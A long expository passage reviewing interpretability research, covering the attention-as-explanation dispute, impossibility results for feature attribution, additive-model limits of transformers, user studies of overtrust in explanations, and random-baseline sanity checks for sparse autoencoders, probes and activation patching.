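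When two explanations conflict, it is useful to work out what each one predicts and run an experiment where the predictions differ. Picking a favourite method or averaging the scores would not resolve the conflict. In the linear example, the experiment takes two changes to the input.

### The dispute over attention weights

The models discussed here turn each word into a vector hₜ and then combine the vectors into a weighted average, Σ αₜhₜ, where the attention weights αₜ add up to 1. Because the model computes these weights itself, they can look like a ready-made explanation, in which a large weight seems to show that the word mattered.

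In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading on models that use an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence and was common before transformers. They first compared how attention and other importance scores ranked the words in a text, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention's correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. In a simpler model that processed every word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

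Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. One model had classified a film review as negative, with a high attention weight on the word "waste". They found different weights that favoured words such as "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. For many texts, they could make the weights almost as different as possible while changing the output by no more than 0.01. Medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception, apparently because a few words determined the output.

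In the extreme case where h₁ and h₂ are identical, any split of attention between them gives the same average. An LSTM mixes information from surrounding words into every vector, so the vector at "was" may carry much of what the model learned from "waste".

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed their second experiment. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained part of the model that computes attention weights and chosen new weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any actual model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could offer one explanation among several, so finding another would not refute it.

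They ran four experiments of their own, scoring models by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 at best.

1. They forced the model to weight every word equally. On a news task, F1 barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. They commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the two news datasets.
2. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. On some texts the attention weights already varied widely, which made the large differences found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.
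3. They handed the attention weights to a simple model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights trained to be misleading. The original weights evidently contained useful information about the words.
4. They trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as those that Jain and Wallace had chosen text by text.

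Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and advised caution in treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. Much of the remaining dispute is about the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace meant a faithful explanation, which has to match what the model computed, but a plausible explanation can be useful to a reader even when others are available. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, describes the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon.

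None of these models was a transformer, which has many attention components in successive layers, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. The argument carries over better. A student who concludes from a picture of attention patterns that a component "reads" a certain word still needs to say what finding would prove this wrong, and to check how much the picture varies between ordinary training runs.

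### An impossibility theorem

Experiments can show that a method failed on certain models, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a whole class of methods cannot reliably predict how the output would change if one feature changed a little. People often want to know this, as when a rejected applicant wonders whether a higher income would help, or a researcher wonders whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

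The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. If there are several baseline inputs, completeness uses the average output over them. Linearity here means that when f is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

There are two assumptions:

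- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about. A black image used as a baseline for a bright photograph would normally qualify.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, some model in the set does the same there and follows simple straight-line pieces outside. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

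Now suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether a model shows behaviour A or behaviour B near the input, such as rising or falling. Let p(A) be the user's chance of recognising A in the least favourable model that shows it, and define p(B) in the same way. The theorem states that

p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1

for every possible rule for reading the scores. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than a coin does.

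The proof constructs different models that receive the same attribution score. In a simple case, a single feature has the value 1, the baseline is 0, and the question is how the model behaves between 0.8 and 1.2. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), and each of these models has f(1) = 1.

| Model | Behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2 | f(0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 with slope 1 | Rises | 0 | 1 |
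| Climbs from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with slope −1 | Falls | 0 | 1 |
| Climbs from 0 to 1 at x = 0.8, then stays level | Flat | 0 | 1 |
| Sinks from 1 to 0.8 at x = 0.8, then rises with slope 1 | Rises | 1 | 0 |

The first three models have the same score but behave differently near the input, and the last has a different score from the first even though the two behave identically there. In general, one can fix any behaviour near the input and then change the model farther away to give the score any value. With more features, one can choose a model that ignores all but one, and linearity reduces the problem to the single-feature case. Completeness, often advertised as a strength of these methods, here ties the score to a distant baseline that is irrelevant to the question.

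The theorem concerns worst-case models, and attribution might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to determine whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the experiments treated each pixel as a feature, and few people need to know what happens when a single pixel changes.

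All of these methods still describe a linear model correctly. Gradients show how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input, because that is what a gradient measures. Anyone who can query the model can also change the input and see what happens to the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would be enough to check the effect of a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this isn't always practical. But sometimes one query is enough, as when Sarti asked a model whether 3 plus 3 equals 7.

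The theorem is a good reason to write down the question before choosing a tool. A question like "Would the output fall if this number rose by 5%?" has a single answer, which one can often find by running the model, whereas "Which features matter?" does not.

### Transformers and additive models

Bau Lab's advice to avoid LIME and SHAP on transformers relies on a proof by Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. An additive model of a text gives every word a weight and adds the weights up:

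F = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ)

LIME fits a linear model to nearby variants of a text. People often read SHAP scores as if they came from such a model, and expect that deleting a word will lower the output by that word's score.

The proof uses texts that repeat a single word. Attention weights add up to 1, so an attention component returns a weighted average of the vectors it receives. When those vectors are identical, the average is the same vector, so each layer passes identical vectors to the next, up to the output. A transformer therefore gives the same answer for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect", whereas an additive model in which "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 adds 1.5 with each repetition. No setting of the transformer's weights can remove this conflict, except in trivial cases, such as a model whose output never changes or depends only on the first word.

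Leemann and colleagues leave out positional embeddings, which tell a real transformer each word's position. With these, a transformer could in theory count the repetitions, but they argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for every possible text. They trained several transformers with positional embeddings on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. When given one word repeated many times, the transformers produced almost constant outputs, while ordinary fully connected networks learned the rule fairly well.

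The result also depends on texts having different lengths. If every text has n words, a component that attends equally to all the words returns their average, and a later layer can multiply by n to recover the sum. The conflict therefore matters more when a method deletes words than when it replaces each one with a neutral placeholder.

The practical danger for users of LIME or SHAP is that they will wrongly predict what happens when a word is deleted. Suppose a model outputs 2 for "perfect", 2 for "perfect perfect" and 0 for an empty text. This is the OR pattern again. Each word in "perfect perfect" has a Shapley value of 1, but deleting one of them leaves the output at 2.

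Leemann and colleagues propose a repair called SLALOM, which gives each word two scores. Its value v is the output the word would produce alone, and its importance s determines how much it counts beside other words:

F = Σ αᵢ · v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ))

In one film review, SLALOM assigned "the" a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

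On another test, SHAP did as well as SLALOM, the repair. Leemann and colleagues deleted words from film reviews in the order of importance each method gave them and scored the results, with lower scores being better. Averaged over three transformers (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2), SHAP and the best version of SLALOM both scored 0.032. LIME scored 0.094, mostly because of a poor result on GPT-2. Integrated gradients scored 0.502 and plain gradients 0.537.

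These figures count against Bau Lab's advice to prefer gradient methods. Leemann and colleagues also class integrated gradients with the methods that correspond to a linear model, so their proof gives no reason to choose it over SHAP. The comparison does favour SHAP, which is itself computed by removing words, and the three models are tiny by current standards. Even so, a student who read the proof but skipped the experiments could easily reach the wrong recommendation.

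Anyone who explains a model with a simpler one should ask whether the simpler model could match the original in principle, then measure how well it predicts the original's outputs on input variants it wasn't fitted to. LIME users can measure this with a few extra queries to the original model.

### Which lessons need practice with LIME or SHAP

A student can learn most of this without running either method.

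| Lesson | What the student needs beforehand | Practice with LIME or SHAP? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random model | The idea of a gradient | No |
| Compare with a random ranking, and suspect the test | The idea of ranking pixels | No |
| Decide what would refute an explanation | Weighted averages | No |
| Turn the question into a prediction and query the model | Completeness, and graphs of simple functions | No |
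| Check that the explanation could fit the model | An account of how LIME fits its linear model | Helpful |
| Find out why two methods disagree | At least two methods and a model to run them on | Yes, for disagreements that involve LIME or SHAP |
| Expect that a model may hide its bias | An account of how LIME and SHAP query a model | Helpful |

Some of these experiments suit a classroom better than others. Randomizing a small network and redrawing a saliency map takes minutes. Repeating the full remove-and-retrain study would require training about 2,700 networks, since Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Their artificial example with 16 features needs only linear regression and shows the main point, that a bad ranking can look good without retraining.

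Disagreement between methods is the lesson that students most need practice to learn. The example with 3x₁ + x₂ shows on paper that two correct methods can differ. Real disagreements also reflect the number of samples, LIME's width σ, the way SHAP fills in missing values, and the baseline. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to keep sampling error small, which a beginner with default settings may not do. Students have to change these settings themselves to learn how far the scores move.

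Students can learn how much an attribution depends on its baseline without using LIME or SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum value, and that nobody could have known in advance which to choose. A student could try both baselines on a small language model and meet the same difficulty. LIME offers one exercise that integrated gradients can't offer as directly. The student fits a simple model, predicts what will happen when a word is removed, and sees the prediction fail.

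## Studies of people who use explanations

Besides taking up course time, teaching classical methods first might give students bad habits. Students who spend weeks reading attribution scores could learn to trust any plausible-looking picture, or to stop looking once they have one explanation that fits. The early lessons would do harm if students carried those habits over to circuits and sparse autoencoders.

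The studies below observe people using a tool that researchers have just given them. These studies can show that people trust explanations too much, but are much less able to show whether a course caused this. A direct test would randomly assign similar students to learn classical or mechanistic methods first, later show all of them a misleading explanation of a language model, and compare how many in each group noticed.

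### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so a person can read each feature's effect directly from a chart.

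The researchers planted six problems based on interviews about what goes wrong in everyday work. They gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

| Planted problem | Participants who found it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One kind of employer listed under three different names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 |
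| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data, proposed for use today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases, too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants found an average of 2.6 problems each. The two that most people found were the easiest to guess from the questions, since Kaur and colleagues asked outright whether the model would work on current data and how the 20 cases could help improve it. For the other four, the questions mentioned only the affected feature, and participants found 11 of a possible 44. They were still fairly confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7.

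Some participants noticed the strange result and explained it away. One saw that age 38 seemed to raise income the most and didn't know why, but decided that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it clearly. Another checked the result by running some tests on the dataset and reported, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the tests used the same altered data, so they would naturally agree with SHAP.

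The participant who accepted the spike because it appeared in the chart was using the GAM, which is interpretable by design, the kind of model Rudin recommends. People can therefore trust such models too much, and a course that replaced SHAP with them would not remove the problem.

A follow-up survey randomly assigned 197 people with machine learning experience to one of the two tools, and to either genuine charts or charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked most important. The altered charts lowered people's confidence in the model but did not significantly change their confidence in the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on the chart explaining a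 single prediction, and more than half did not understand that chart at all.

In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues do not report familiarity with interpretability, or with the tool itself, as a significant predictor of either outcome. If learning SHAP made people credulous, those who already knew it might have been more willing to deploy the model. But respondents rated their own familiarity, and the analysis was exploratory. It also held confidence in the explanations constant, so it would miss any effect familiarity had by raising that confidence. The result for experience does not show that practice makes people careful either, because careful people may stay in the field longer.

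The survey assigned the tools at random, so the two groups of users can be compared. After the same kind of tutorial, GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. If a course includes SHAP, this is a reason to allow more teaching time for it.

### Missing a mistake in plain sight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruiting 3,800 laypeople online for four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, and some participants also saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, which explained those predictions exactly.

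People who saw a model with just two coefficients were better at guessing what it would predict. The important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of seeing the coefficients on this apartment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | People stayed closer to the model's bad prediction |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 750 | The same |
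| 3. People made their own estimates before meeting the model | 1,000 | No significant difference |
| 4. Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | 800 | The same as in experiment 1 without the warning, and no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people were overloaded with information and missed the unusual number of bathrooms because they were busy with the coefficients. If so, the problem is inattention more than misplaced trust in explanations, and it needs a different remedy. A teacher could have students study the input and write down their own prediction before they open the explanation. The minimal-pairs exercise at Stanford already uses this order. Experiment 3 fits the idea, though it differed from the first two in other ways, including a shorter practice phase.

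The coefficients shown to participants were the model itself, so the result cannot be due to an unfaithful explanation. An accurate circuit diagram might distract a researcher in the same way. However, the participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and a trained researcher may know better where to look.

### Looking for faults with attribution maps

Two further studies used image classifiers and included many people with technical training. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people recruited through a university mailing list acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's breed predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

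One model worked properly. The faulty conditions included a model with a random final layer, a model trained on random labels, and a model tested on breeds it had never learned. Participants rejected all three, mostly because the breed names were wrong. This was sensible, because checking a name is quicker and more conclusive than checking an explanation map.

A fourth fault was harder to catch. In that model's training data each breed always appeared against the same background, such as a canyon for beagles, so the model could learn the background and still name the dog correctly. The average ratings depended heavily on the type of map:

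| Map | Sound model | Model trained with matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. That seems too harsh for the first two rows, where ratings fell by more than 1.5 points and most participants said the map highlighted an unexpected part of the image. But some still recommended the model, and with integrated gradients the faulty model did slightly better than the sound one. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show how much the maps helped or hurt.

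In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group that saw no explanation. The rest of the 200 participants saw SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, and influence functions rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. The table gives median ratings on the same 1 to 5 scale.

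| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV users who had received the warning rejected the spurious model. But the warning also lowered their rating of the sound model by a point, so it may have made them more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it did.

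The bottom row fits poorly with the claim that plausible pictures inflate trust. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps trusted the spurious model less than people who saw no explanation, a statistically significant difference.

Tests without human participants help explain why people struggled. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Attribution maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but gave no clear sign of a problem when it was absent. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. For the blur, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for. An attribution map can therefore support a suspicion that someone already has, sometimes wrongly, but is a poor source of new ones. Better teaching could help students choose the right images to test, but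 it could not add information that the maps lack.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether an explanation reveals an unknown spurious signal, and argues that some post-hoc methods may be effective after all. The dispute is about what the explanations contain, so even if the paper is right, people might not notice the signal.

### Expertise, fluent text and mechanistic tools

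Knowing the subject matter does not seem to protect people from unwarranted trust either. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 university teachers about models that predict whether students will pass a course. The teachers compared LIME and SHAP explanations without knowing which was which. They had no consistent favourite and often chose a "confounder" explanation. More than 85% could still use the explanations to decide how to redesign a course. So people can easily act on an explanation before anyone has established that it is right.

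More recent results vary with the task. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) gave people explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for deciding which settings to try next. Their performance and understanding improved, with no evidence of over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that explanations could improve performance in tutoring decisions under certain conditions, particularly for novices, but warned of both over-reliance and under-reliance. Neither task resembles searching for a hidden fault in a model, where the explanation itself may be misleading.

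*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not judge its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons led people to defer to wrong recommendations. Alignment students read a great deal of fluent text too, including models' written reasoning and the labels that language models write for sparse autoencoder features. If fluency is what misleads people, these students will face the same problem even if they skip LIME.

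There is less evidence on trained people using tools for such labels. *DECODE* (2026) presents a system that helps people find out why an automated interpretation has failed. The system divides the diagnosis into three stages and uses agreement among several explainers and metrics as a sign of reliability, although agreement is an imperfect guide, as it was with LIME and SHAP. In case studies, three domain experts used the system to identify the main source of failures. This is encouraging for the tool, but three case studies cannot show whether experts in mechanistic methods are less credulous than users of SHAP.

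### Warnings, forced checks and courses

Researchers can separate the effect of a tool from the effect of teaching only if they vary the teaching. The four main studies mostly kept it the same.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, survey | The tool, and genuine or false charts | A tutorial of the same kind for everyone |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible coefficients, number of features, and a warning in experiment 4 | Written instructions and practice on 3 to 10 apartments |
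| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | The map and the fault | A quick guide to the breeds and the interface |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | The explanation, the model and a warning | The warning, for one group |

The best evidence that a warning helps comes from the apartment study. When a message in red pointed out that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take this into account, their estimates moved further from the model's bad predictions. But somebody had to know which apartments were unusual before writing the message. A safety researcher facing an unknown fault will not get such a precise warning. The 2022 study's warning about spurious signals was closer to the researcher's situation, and it helped much less.

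Another approach is to make people check an answer before they accept it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends asking users why a recommendation might be wrong. *AI Knows Best?* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that "cognitive forcing functions" of this type can reduce over-reliance. Teachers could apply this by requiring students to name a result that would refute an explanation before they submit it, though students might not continue to do so after the course.

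In *Show Me How* (2025), people used a chatbot that helped them act on counterfactual explanations. Those who already knew about the weaknesses of language models were more cautious than novices. Comparing these existing groups can't show whether the knowledge made people cautious, because cautious people may also be more likely to seek it out. The study did not measure over-reliance directly, and it did not test the tutorials and warnings it recommends for novices.

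None of these studies compares a critical course with an uncritical one, or either with no course. Kaur's participants had a printed tutorial based on the software's documentation. Harvard's explainable-AI course, by contrast, listed Kaur's study and the apartment experiments as reading for week 2, two weeks before LIME and SHAP. Overtrust after a printed tutorial is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a course like Harvard's.

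A fair test could use existing technology. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies how correct an attribution is and asks people to predict the model's output. Teachers could randomly assign students to different courses, then give them a similar task that includes some false explanations of a language model's internals. They could repeat the task a few months later to see which habits had lasted.

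## Whether mechanistic interpretability repeated attribution's mistakes

One argument for teaching alignment students about saliency maps is that researchers who don't know how an earlier method failed will make the same mistakes with a new one. If that is right, an hour on the randomization test could save a future researcher months of work. There is good evidence that mechanistic researchers repeated some of attribution's mistakes, but much less that they did so because nobody had told them about saliency maps.

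### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check by hand, so researchers score them automatically. A language model generates a short description of each feature from texts that activate it. Researchers then give a language model the description and more texts with some words marked, and it predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. If the predictions are usually correct, the feature gets a high score.

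In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has to learn anything for its features to score well. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, training autoencoders on several layers of five versions of each network and scoring 100 features per autoencoder.

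| Version of the network | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random except embeddings | All weights except those that turn words into vectors and back |
| Fully random | All weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Noise control | The input: each occurrence of a word becomes a new random vector, while the weights stay trained |

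In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, and only the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. On other common measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, the random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the noise control.

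Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained networks from the random ones, which was how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks, while features of the random networks mostly fired on one word or a few. In one fully random network, the top examples for a feature in layer 20 were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the feature fired on "Stark" each time. The language model described it as nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something. A reader who saw only that description could easily think the feature represented an abstract concept.

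The automated scores for trained and random networks are similar, which closely resembles what happened with saliency maps, where Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for both. Heap and colleagues say they modelled their test on the one for saliency maps. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to that earlier test also applies here. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder that finds a "Stark" feature may be describing the network correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this. They claim that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have learned something from trained networks, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

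### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder rather than the language model. They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, a popular type of autoencoder, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered a decent result, but it found only three of the 3,200 features. Another type, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and three other types found 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the difference could not be detected from the usual measure of reconstruction.

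Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real models Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. One baseline froze the decoder vectors at random values, another froze the encoder vectors, and a third let the decoder vectors move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They trained everything else as usual. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

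| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Predicting a concept from five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder with near-random directions scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

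Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. They compare the trained autoencoders with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline matched the autoencoders on every test. In their own statistical tests, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in 41 of 60 comparisons of one-feature prediction and editing.

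The near-random baseline also has more freedom than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline could therefore move substantially towards real features, and its good editing score may partly reflect what it learned. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68, still well above the 0.55 for directions that were kept fixed.

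A score of 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature is weak evidence of a good decomposition, because random directions score 0.69. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will probably correlate with the concept by luck. Hooker and colleagues had exposed the same weakness in attribution by comparing it with random pixel rankings.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

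In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that their own field has the same problem. They randomized all the weights of BERT, an early transformer, then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of unseen reviews better than chance.

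The correlations are much like the salmon's, since about one in twenty unrelated directions will pass that threshold by luck. The probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network holds information about its input, whereas a dead fish holds none about photographs. The network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, so the probe can learn which activations tend to occur in bad reviews. Information about sentiment is therefore present, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

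To catch this mistake, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on many random copies of the network. If B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

They tried this with 20 random copies. Probes for sentiment on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies significantly only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the location of places clearly beat the random baseline by the final layers.

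The sentiment test was too small to rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment. With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained network passes only if it beats all of them. If one copy does at least as well, p rises to 0.095. Méloux and colleagues also report that the trained network's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, which suggests that a larger test might have found something.

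Méloux and colleagues regard the comparison with random networks as a very low bar. Their deeper complaint is that the available data often fit several incompatible explanations, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways and either is enough to produce a behaviour. A circuit containing just one of them passes the usual tests, whichever one it is. This is the same problem as with the OR gate, and comparing against more random networks would not settle which circuit to report. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then report how uncertain they are. The recommendation applies to circuits and probes as much as to SHAP.

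### Illusions in neurons and in patching

Comparing results across datasets can also expose a misleading explanation. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the common practice of interpreting a single neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they share. In BERT, a neuron could seem to stand for one concept when the texts came from one dataset and a different concept when they came from another. Each interpretation looked convincing alone, so, as with LIME and SHAP, a researcher had to run the analysis twice to notice the conflict.

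Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a subtler problem in activation patching. Because a feature may correspond to a single direction in a component's activations, researchers often replace only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. The output can then change as expected even if the direction does not represent the feature.

A toy network shows how this can go wrong. For an input x, its three hidden values are h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

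y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with input 5, although the patch left the third value unchanged. The patch used the variation in the disconnected first value to make the dormant second value nonzero, which changed the output.

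Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on the task from ARENA's circuit exercise, where the model has to name Mary as the person John gave something to. An earlier study had concluded that the eighth MLP layer, one of the blocks between the attention layers, contributes almost nothing to this task. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in that layer. Patching it made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference is gone and anything higher means it has reversed.

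| What they patched in the MLP layer | Fall in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction found by gradient descent | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

Patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, which is suspicious. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had an effect of 140.7%, and a similar removal lowered that only to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore ask for evidence beyond the change in output rather than rejecting the technique. They also use dormant directions to explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

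In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would consider sound. They attribute the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the paper with moving the field forward. The two sides nearly agree about the toy network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the choice of faithful direction there is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the directions' roles. They maintain that no such simple rotation would remove the problem in GPT-2.

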